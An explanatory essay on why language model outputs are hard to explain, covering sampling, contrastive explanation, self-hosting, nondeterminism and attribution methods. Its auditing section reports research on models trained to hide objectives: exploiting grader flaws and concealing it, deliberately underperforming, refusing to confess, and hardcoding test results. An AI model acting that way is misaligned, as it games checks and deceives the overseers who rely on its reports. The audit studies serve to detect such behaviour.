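# Why a specific neural network output is hard to explain, wherever the model runs

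## What happens when a language model writes an answer, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from arithmetic on a very large store of numbers, which are set during training rather than written by a person. Chatbots, coding assistants and many automated decision aids use such models. The computer can save every number it calculates while producing an answer, but nobody can in general say why the model gave that answer rather than another. This is true on a home laptop and in a company's data centre, because the arithmetic is the same in both. Explainable AI and interpretability are the research fields that work on this problem.

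### From the prompt to the next word

Suppose a bank employee gives a model this prompt, the text for the model to continue: "The applicant missed two payments and has a stable job. The application should be". The case and all its numbers are invented.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It mostly keeps common English words whole but splits words in other languages more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, each vector had 512 numbers. At this stage, "payments" gets the same vector in a loan file as in a novel, apart from some information about its position in the text.

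The network's layers let it use context to interpret each token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" means the road. To handle such cases, attention layers carry information between token positions. An attention layer computes three vectors for each position, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". It multiplies each position's query with the keys from that position and every earlier one to get relevance scores, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the corresponding values in those proportions. A feedforward layer then transforms the result at each position separately. The network stacks 12 to 96 or more of these pairs of layers.

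No layer overwrites what came before. Each one adds its result to a running vector for the token position, so that after one pair of layers the vector is

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the feedforward layer adds.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The textbook's picture of it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the final layer, the vector at the last position, the one for "be", is its starting value plus everything the layers have added.

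Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the layers turn one vector into the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion trained numbers, nearly all of them weights. Activations are the vectors and scores that a model computes for each input, so they change with a new prompt while the weights stay the same.

A last set of weights converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but in the loan example only three score high enough to matter: "approved" 2.0, "rejected" 1.5 and "reviewed" 0.5. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, here 13.52.

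| Next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.547 |
| rejected | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.33 | 0.547 to 0.878 |
| reviewed | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 0.878 to 1 |

The software now draws a random number between 0 and 1. Say it draws 0.71. The next word is "rejected".

A program that always takes the likeliest token would have written "approved" instead, but Jurafsky and Martin report that people rarely run large models this way because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Most systems sample, often with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "approved" in the loan example rises to 0.71 and that of "rejected" drops to 0.26. The model's operator chooses the temperature, which is not part of the network.

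The software then adds "rejected" to the end of the prompt and runs the whole calculation again for the next token. Everything that follows depends on the word already drawn, including any reason the model writes. If the random number had been 0.40, the text would have continued from "approved", probably with reasons for approving.

### A complete record of the arithmetic

A full log kept by the bank would contain the tokens, the weights, every product and sum in every layer, the three logits and the number 0.71. An auditor could replay the log on any computer, or in principle on paper, and would get "rejected" each time. A typical line might be "layer 31, position 17, entry 207, 0.0183 × −1.442 = −0.0264". A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would produce hundreds of billions of such lines for a single token.

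Although every line is correct and nothing is missing, the auditor could not tell the applicant what counted against them or whether a third missed payment would have made any difference.

Size is part of the trouble, though only part of it. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, describes a car that belches black smoke. Its owner wants to know why, and God hands over a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. Lipton remarks that this "may not be much help". Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, so an owner who removes one of them may only succeed in stopping the engine. The log of the loan answer has the same defect. Nearly all the weights in it also take part in the model's answers about chickens and roads, and the log has no mark on the few places, if there are a few, where the applicant's fate turned.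 (One hypothesis about why the weights are so hard to read, superposition, holds that a network packs many overlapping meanings into the same numbers.)

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, distinguishes causal attribution from explanation. Causal attribution means extracting a chain of causes and displaying it. An explanation must also select from that chain what matters to the person who asks. Miller adds that finding the causes is in many cases the easy part, since the underlying models make them accessible and well understood. The causes of a language model's output are all accessible to anyone with the weights, but hardly anyone would call them well understood.

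### What a person may be asking

Someone who asks why the model wrote "rejected" may be asking any of several questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

The applicant probably wants to know which parts of the prompt mattered, such as whether the missed payments raised the score for "rejected" or the stable job lowered it. The full prompt may be longer than the user's text, because operators usually put a system prompt, a standing instruction, in front of it. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long.

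An engineer is more likely to ask which layers or activation patterns raised "rejected" to 1.5 and held "reviewed" down at 0.5.

A regulator might also ask what in the training made the model this way. During training, the model is given text whose next word is already known, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. If a training document had continued with "rejected" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.33, the penalty would have been about 1.1, and the training procedure would have shifted the weights slightly to reduce it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The logit of 1.5 is the result of an enormous number of these small shifts, most of them from documents that had nothing to do with loans.

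*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these three questions as one mathematical problem. In each case, a method takes a given output and assigns a score to each part of the input, each component of the network or each training example. The shared form is useful, but it can obscure how much the meaning of a score varies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for instance, says users should be able to find out where any output comes from, and proposes retrieving the training examples that most resemble it, though an example can closely resemble an output without having done much to produce it.

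A chatbot asked why it wrote "rejected" might reply that two missed payments point to a higher risk of default. That may be sound reasoning about lending, but Miller, following earlier work, would call it a justification, which shows why a decision is a good one and need not describe how it came about. Miller also takes up a similar distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. "How come the model wrote 'rejected'?" certainly has an answer, but it is far less clear whether "what for?" has one.

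Last comes chance. In the loan example the network's own contribution ended with three probabilities, and a random number did the rest. If the bank submitted the same prompt a thousand times it should expect about 330 rejections, 550 approvals and 120 reviews. (Repeated runs can also differ for other reasons, which have to do with hardware and software.)

These questions concern different steps in a single causal history. Training produced the weights, the weights and the prompt produced the logits, the logits and the random number produced the word, and the word became part of the prompt for whatever reason the model wrote next. Some similar-sounding questions fall outside that history. *Position* (2026), which argues that explaining an AI system is fundamentally a search for causes, contrasts "How can I change my loan rejection?" with "Why are most successful applicants male?" The first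 question is about one decision, but the second is about the world the data came from, so studying the network alone can't answer it.

### Rejected rather than what?

Settling the kind of "why" still leaves the question incomplete. In Lipton's example, a farmer in India explains a famine there by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

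Philosophers call this contrastive explanation. The event that happened is the fact, the alternative that did not happen is the foil, and the explanation has to cite something that made the difference between them. People often leave the foil unsaid. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean rather than leave it closed, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "She was hot" answers only the first well. According to Miller, most authors in the area hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. This is still disputed. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that holds all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that holds none really are, and a compatibilist view that the disagreement is merely linguistic. The dispute doesn't need to be settled to explain language models, because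 on any of these views many of the questions people ask come with a contrast.

A foil also reduces how much an explanation has to include. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", we only need to mention the eight legs, not the eyes, wings or stinger. Lipton showed that if the foil is just "anything else", we have to list every cause, which for a language model means the full log.

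Philosophers disagree about what counts as making the difference. David Lewis proposed that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example was his trip to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains the choice, but his wish to see good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes in its 1990 wording, requires a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event for the foil.

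In a softmax, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit for "rejected" is 0.5 lower than the logit for "approved", so "rejected" is e to the power −0.5, or about 0.61, times as probable as "approved". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this ratio unchanged. The words "The application should be" presumably raise the logits of the decision words together, so they help explain why the model wrote "rejected" rather than "purple", but not why it wrote "rejected" rather than "approved".

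Lipton's condition works best with two separate histories, such as those of two patients, one of whom fell ill. But in the loan answer, a single calculation produced the scores of both fact and foil. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, illustrates the same gap with a coin heavily biased towards heads. The bias explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails, even though there is only one toss. Sober's replacement condition covers both kinds of case. A cause explains why E happened rather than A only if it helped to bring about E and to prevent A. It must also have made E more probable than A, so a fair coin cannot explain heads rather than tails.

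Under Sober's rule, the network's computation can explain why the loan answer was "rejected" rather than "reviewed", because the network gave "rejected" a probability of 0.33 and "reviewed" 0.12. It cannot explain why the answer was "rejected" rather than "approved", because the network gave "approved" a higher probability, 0.55. Explaining that contrast also requires the random number, 0.71, which fell in the range assigned to "rejected". Sober grants that a true deterministic account explains every such contrast, and the full log, including the random number, is such an account. But he deliberately sets aside what comes to a person's mind, which is what the auditor was missing.

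The missed payments help answer a different question, which is why "rejected" had a probability of 0.33 rather than, say, the 0.05 it would have had for an applicant with a clean record (again an invented figure). The prompt, the internal steps and the training all help explain that difference. A researcher can also test it directly. Lipton observed that we would ideally compare the same patient with and without the illness, but we settle for comparing two patients because the ideal comparison is impossible. With a language model, we can very nearly make the ideal comparison, because the weights stay fixed and anyone who can see the probabilities can run the prompt twice with one phrase changed.

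### Three standards for an explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, judges explanations by whether they reflect the underlying computation, whether users find them understandable, and whether they help users reach their goals. We can keep the first two criteria, faithfulness and understandability, as they are. Usefulness is harder to apply in general because it depends on the user. A stricter criterion serves much of the same purpose. It requires an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or to a value inside the model.

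The claim "The missed payments raised the chance of rejection" is easy to understand. It is faithful if the mention of missed payments pushed the score for "rejected" up relative to the others. It also implies a prediction that if the missed payments are removed and nothing else changes, the probability of "rejected" should fall. If the probability stays at 0.33, the explanation is doubtful, even if it sounded reasonable.

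Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, describe an imagined clinic whose explanations have this third property and then lose it. A rule decides which patients with chest pain see a cardiologist the same day. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the blood marker troponin and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 for a clear non-cardiac cause. The threshold is 2. One patient has 1.5 points until the troponin result comes back raised, which brings the score to 2.5. The nurse can say exactly which result changed the decision and what would reverse it. Later the clinic adds a chatbot that gives fluent reasons, but when the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. This is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how often real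 chatbots behave like this. It does show that the rule meets all three standards because the explanation and the computation are the same four lines.

An explanation of a large network's output can be faithful, predictive or easy to understand without being all three. The full log of the computation is faithful, and one can rerun it with a changed input to predict the effect of any intervention, but no one can understand it. A chatbot's stated reason is easy to understand but may be unfaithful. A short rule fitted to thousands of the model's loan answers could predict new ones quite well and still describe a procedure that the network never carries out. According to the thesis, explanations are by nature simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of what the model does, so faithfulness will usually be a matter of degree.

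Of the three, ease of understanding is the most dangerous to rely on alone. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a less likely account that convinces may work better than the true one. The bank might be content with such an account, but the applicant would not be, because they want to know whether clearing the missed payments would change the answer.

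## What does running a model on your own hardware reveal, and what stays hidden?

Suppose the bank from the loan example stops paying an outside company for answers. It downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and runs it on its own server. The managers still won't be able to explain every answer, even though the whole computation happens on a machine the bank owns. But they can save every activation, and no supplier can change the model overnight.

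### Which obstacles self-hosting removes

In *How the machine thinks*, a study of spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret. Many people lack the technical skill to understand an algorithm even when they can see it. The third source is machine learning itself and the scale at which these systems work.

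Running an open-weight model removes much of the secrecy, although the developer usually keeps the training data private. It does not give the bank the skill to understand the model, and the bank may notice this lack of skill more than before because it no longer has a supplier to ask. The opacity of machine learning itself does not change.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel asks what remains opaque to experts who built a system themselves, when neither secrecy nor lack of skill is the obstacle. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they might have. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. A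 person can have any one of these without the others.

Self-hosting helps most with run transparency. The bank can find out which prompt, software version, chip and random number were used to produce a given answer. Some faults can't be detected without this information. In Creel's example of a telescope carried by a balloon, cosmic rays flip bits in the memory and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal the problem, because the program is correct.

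The bank also gets some structural transparency, since it can read the code and follow each neuron's response through the layers. But it lacks functional transparency. A neural network involves two algorithms: the training procedure, which people wrote and understand well, and the procedure the network learned, which nobody wrote. Creel concludes that we can trace a network's calculation and still not know why it classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

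Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, suggested that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine every step. Creel also objects that checking the steps of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and that a single traced path may be unrepresentative. For example, a program might have thousands of complicated paths, and the traced one might be the only simple one, which prints an error message. The bank would therefore learn little about how the model will treat the next applicant by replaying the log of one applicant's answer.

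### What each party can see

The table compares a customer who can only send prompts and read answers, a bank that runs an open-weight model itself, and a developer that runs its own model for customers.

| | Customer with output-only access | Operator of an open-weight model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A product name, behind which the model may change | The exact file | The exact file |
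| System prompt | Only the customer's own instructions | All of it | All of it |
| Logs | Prompts and answers, sometimes token probabilities | Anything the operator decides to record | Anything the developer decides to record |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to intervene | On the prompt and a few settings | On the prompt, weights and activations | The same, plus the training itself |
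| Training data | General categories at most | Usually general categories | Yes |
| Ready-made interpretability tools | Rarely any for the model in use | For some popular models | Its own |

Running a model on your own hardware hides some information from its developer. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the company that trained it never sees the bank's system prompt or logs. The bank then has the record of the run that produced a particular loan answer, while the developer has the record of the training.

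Developers describe their training data in broad terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists web crawling, data from Anthropic's products, licensing, human annotation and model-generated text. Such a list names no individual documents, so an outsider cannot use it to find the examples that shaped a particular answer. People who download a model's weights usually don't get the training documents either.

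A lack of interpretability tools is less of an obstacle than it used to be, provided the operator picks a model that has them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the tools on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. They include programs that translate activations into English for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to name, for several sizes of Qwen model. Most of these tools read only one layer, and they have to be trained separately for each model, so an operator whose model is missing from the site would have to train them. Lin and Chanin also warn that the English translations can be confabulations.

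### Internal access without owning the machine

People can inspect a model's internals in a web browser with Neuronpedia's tools, without running the model themselves, so seeing them doesn't depend on having the hardware nearby.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), described in *NNsight and NDIF*, so that researchers could experiment on large open-weight models that they cannot run themselves. The researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, marking which internal values to read and which to overwrite. The software turns these instructions into a file called an intervention graph and sends it to a server that already has the model loaded. The server applies the instructions while running the model, then returns the values that the researcher wanted to save.

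In one demonstration, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the continuation, for example from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes about three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't need a copy of the weights.

Remote access of this kind can even be better than a basement server, because most basement servers can't hold the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The survey dates from 2024, and small models have improved greatly since then, but anyone who insists on local hardware is still limited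 to the models that fit on it.

If a local program offers only a text box, its user can see only the model's outputs, even though the model runs on their own computer. If the weights are stored on the disk in readable form, a technician can load them into other software and inspect the activations. If the supplier has encrypted the weights or sealed the device, owning the computer gives the user very little beyond privacy.

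Commercial services mostly choose to withhold their models' internals, so their customers can't do what NDIF's users do. A provider could sell access to activations from its data centre, but it would risk revealing more about its model.

### Knowing which model answered

To explain an answer, we have to know which model produced it. Self-hosting makes this easier, but people often run a quantised copy to fit modest hardware, and it can be mistaken for the published model. Quantising rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it takes less space. The published file of Qwen3.6-27B is 55.6 gigabytes, or about 16 bits for each of its 27 billion weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, tried a quantised version of 16.8 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per weight.

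Changing a model's weights changes the function it computes, even if the two versions agree on most prompts. If the logit of "approved" is 2.0 and rounding the weights raises the logit of "rejected" from 1.5 to 2.1, a program that always picks the most likely word would reject an applicant whom the original model would have approved.

An explanation worked out on the quantised copy applies to that copy, which is what the bank needs if the copy made the decision. But the bank would have to check whether the developer's safety tests still apply, and whether a tool trained on the original model's activations interprets the copy's activations correctly.

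Customers of a hosted service have a harder time knowing which model they are using. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider could charge for an expensive model and return answers from a cheaper one. The customer would see only text, which might look much the same from either model.

Providers can also alter a model's behaviour without replacing it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a June 2026 case involving Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Anthropic wrote in its published report on the model that an automatic filter would look for people using it to develop advanced language models, which the terms of service forbade. When the filter detected such use, the system would quietly make the answers worse, for instance by changing the prompt or adding a vector to the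 activations. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly substituting another model, Opus 4.8. Forethought worries that another company could do something similar to a small group of users without telling anyone. Those users would then wrongly look for the cause of a poor answer in the trained model, which might have answered well without the interference.

Several groups are working on ways to prove which model ran. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, describes three of the main approaches:

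- In confidential computing, the chip itself certifies which software and model it has loaded. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection is weak against someone who can physically tamper with the machine.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation took place as described, without revealing the weights. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model.
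- In recomputation, a checker runs the same input again and compares the outputs.

Anthropic calls its work in this area "inference verification" (formerly "provable inference"). In an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* dated 19 October 2026, the company reports a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures caught one very rare, harmless error. Anthropic performs the check on itself, and the update doesn't mention any way for customers to perform it.

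A successful check would establish which computation produced the loan answer, but not why it produced that answer. An auditor could still use the check to confirm that the model in use is the one the bank tested.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Recomputation works only if the same input gives the same output. In practice, answers vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit and draws no random number. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation to the way computers add numbers.

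Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits would round 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 would give 1230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1230 + 8 to 1240. The total therefore depends on the order in which the numbers are added. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, so small differences like this can reach the logits.

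Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. Many engineers had thought the chip caused different results from identical runs because it works on thousands of sums in parallel and, they assumed, combines them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines found that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

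The order of addition changes because of other users. To save time, a server processes requests in batches. The fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch, so the software adds in a different order for a large batch than for a small one. If the server received exactly the same group of requests twice, it would return the same answers. But a customer can't see who else is using the service, so the answer seems to change for no reason.

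To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The model then continued with "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8. The answers split further later in the text.

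The engineers then rewrote the software so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size, and all thousand answers came out identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. Developers have since used deterministic software in large training runs, with a reported slowdown of around 5%. Another remedy is to keep the weights in 16-bit form but do the arithmetic with 32 bits. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, so they are less likely to change a word, although the order of addition can still vary.

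Popular open-source servers also process requests in batches, so self-hosting alone doesn't make outputs reproducible, but it does give the operator control over the traffic. The bank could run one request at a time, or record the size of each batch, which takes one extra number for each pass through the network. An engineer who has that number and uses the same weights, software, hardware and division of the model between chips can reproduce an output down to the last bit. The complete log of the loan answer would need to include these details too. Otherwise, an auditor might replay it on a machine that adds the numbers in a different order and, in a close case, get a different word.

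In the loan example, the logits for "approved" and "rejected" were 0.5 apart, a gap that rounding errors would rarely close. In the Feynman answers, by contrast, the model must have scored the two continuations almost equally at the point where they split. Batch size therefore explains why a particular run produced "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York", but not why the two were nearly tied or why "Boston" scored much lower.

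The thousand identical answers were no easier to explain than the 80 different ones, but reproducibility makes explanations easier to test. If an unchanged rerun always gives the same answer, and removing one phrase gives a different answer, the removal must have caused the difference.

### What internal access has achieved in audits

The bank can now read and change every number in its model, so it should be able to learn more about it than a customer can. Researchers have tested this idea with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and other people try to identify it.

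In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The fourth team had output-only access. This is limited evidence for the value of internal access, because only one team went without it, and that team also lacked the training data, which the others could search. We therefore can't tell how much access to the weights and activations contributed. In a similar 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, output-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

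To create a test they could repeat many times, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

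With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with tools that use only the model's text. These tools change the usual conversation format and have a helper model write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that gives the model raw text to continue, 53.2% with one that makes the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words.

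The tools that read or change activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the success rate was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. One of the tools, which pushes the activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made the models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

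How much the internal tools helped varied by model. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With either of two text-only tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. For the model that favoured Anthropic staff, none of the internal tools helped. Making that model write the user's messages worked almost every time, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, a clue the agent then followed up.

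The investigating agent was part of the problem. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder provided a good hint, features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. It had the evidence and failed to interpret it, which is a new form of Burrell's lack of skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between having a useful tool and using it well may narrow as agents improve.

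Even given their results, an operator can still have an advantage over a customer. To have the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, the investigator must control the exact text that enters the model. An operator always has this control, but a customer has it only if the provider allows it. Self-hosting is therefore useful to the bank even if nobody there examines the model's activations.

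The models in AuditBench may also be unusual, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave each one a single behaviour through a short extra round of training. This may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. Auditors also look for general tendencies. If the bank discovered that its model was biased against people with unstable jobs, the bias would be a likely cause of many rejections, but the bank would still have to check whether it affected the applicant in question.

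### What European law requires

In the European Union, the legal duty to explain an automated decision does not depend on where the model runs. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this provision in case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls for a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A bank could not meet this standard by handing over the weights or a complete log, and the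 words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the process. For certain high-risk decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, whether it rents the model or hosts it. The date this right takes effect is less clear. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that a 2026 amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the definition of high-risk systems in the postponed part.

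## Can the answer be traced to parts of the prompt?

Input attribution methods score each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers use them to find out, for example, which facts in a file counted against a refused applicant. Some of these methods work on rented models as well as downloaded ones. Different methods can give different scores for the same answer, even when each is used correctly.

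### Two ways to score the same two facts

The loan prompt contains two facts, the missed payments and the stable job. Suppose an analyst at the bank runs four versions of it and records the probability of "rejected" each time.

| Facts in the prompt | Probability of "rejected" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Only the missed payments | 0.60 |
| Only the stable job | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.33 |

The leave-one-out method starts from the full prompt and removes one fact at a time. Removing the missed payments lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.10, so they score 0.23. Removing the job raises it to 0.60, so the job scores −0.27. By this measure, the job mattered slightly more than the missed payments, and it helped the applicant.

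Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to two facts in a prompt, the analyst starts with neither fact, adds them in each order, and averages each fact's contribution.

| Order | Missed payments add | Stable job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Payments first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.33 − 0.60 = −0.27 |
| Job first | 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.23 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |
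| Average | 0.315 | −0.185 |

Now the payments mattered more. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the output would change if one fact were removed from this file. Shapley values divide the whole difference between the output for this file and the output for one with neither fact, so they add up to 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13.

Smaller choices can also reverse the order. If the analyst measures changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), leave-one-out gives 1.49 for the payments and −1.11 for the job, which puts the payments ahead. Replacing a fact instead of deleting it can have the same effect. An applicant with a clean record had a probability of 0.05, against 0.10 for a file that doesn't mention payments. Measured against the clean record, the payments score 0.28, just above the job's 0.27. Deletion can also leave text so unnatural that the model's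 output reveals little about the original. Huang and Chan (2026) discuss this problem in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

Leave-one-out can underrate information that the prompt repeats. If the file mentioned the missed payments twice, removing either mention might change nothing, and both would score close to zero. Shapley values would share the credit between them, because they average over different orders of adding the parts, and each mention is added before the other in some of those orders.

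Both methods need only outputs, provided the service returns probabilities. If it returns only words, the analyst has to estimate each probability from many runs. Even with a thousand runs of each version, the gap of 0.04 between the sizes of the two leave-one-out scores would have a standard error of about 0.035, so the analyst still couldn't be confident which fact ranked first. The amount of computation is a bigger problem for Shapley values, because a prompt with 20 sentences has more than a million possible subsets. People therefore use approximations such as SHAP, but *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even SHAP can take a lot of computation on long text.

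Agreement among several methods may not be a good reason to trust them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with other scoring methods on features inside a model, then changed those features directly to measure their effects. The methods' agreement with each other did not track their agreement with the measured effects.

### Gradients and attention

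With internal access, an analyst can score words without deleting any by using the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one number in the input rose slightly. The gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. If ten missed payments make rejection almost certain, a slight change to that part of the input barely affects the output, so its gradient is near zero even though the missed payments decided the case.

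Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a row of blank tokens, and ends at the real prompt:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input written as vectors, b is the baseline, F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

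To apply this to the loan, we can represent each fact with a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), using p for the payments and j for the job. The simplest formula that fits all four probabilities is F = 0.20 + 0.40p − 0.10j − 0.17pj. Its gradient for p is 0.40 − 0.17j. As p and j rise together from 0 to 1, this gradient falls from 0.40 to 0.23, with an average of 0.315. The gradient for j goes from −0.10 to −0.27, with an average of −0.185. These averages equal the Shapley values because the invented formula is so simple. A real network behaves less regularly, and most of the path runs through vectors partway between a blank and a word, which don't correspond to any possible text.

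Attention weights measure how much each position draws on each earlier one. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them. But a large weight does not show that the information changed the output, since later layers may not use it. Each attention layer also has many heads, each with its own set of weights, and averaging across them gives unreliable scores.

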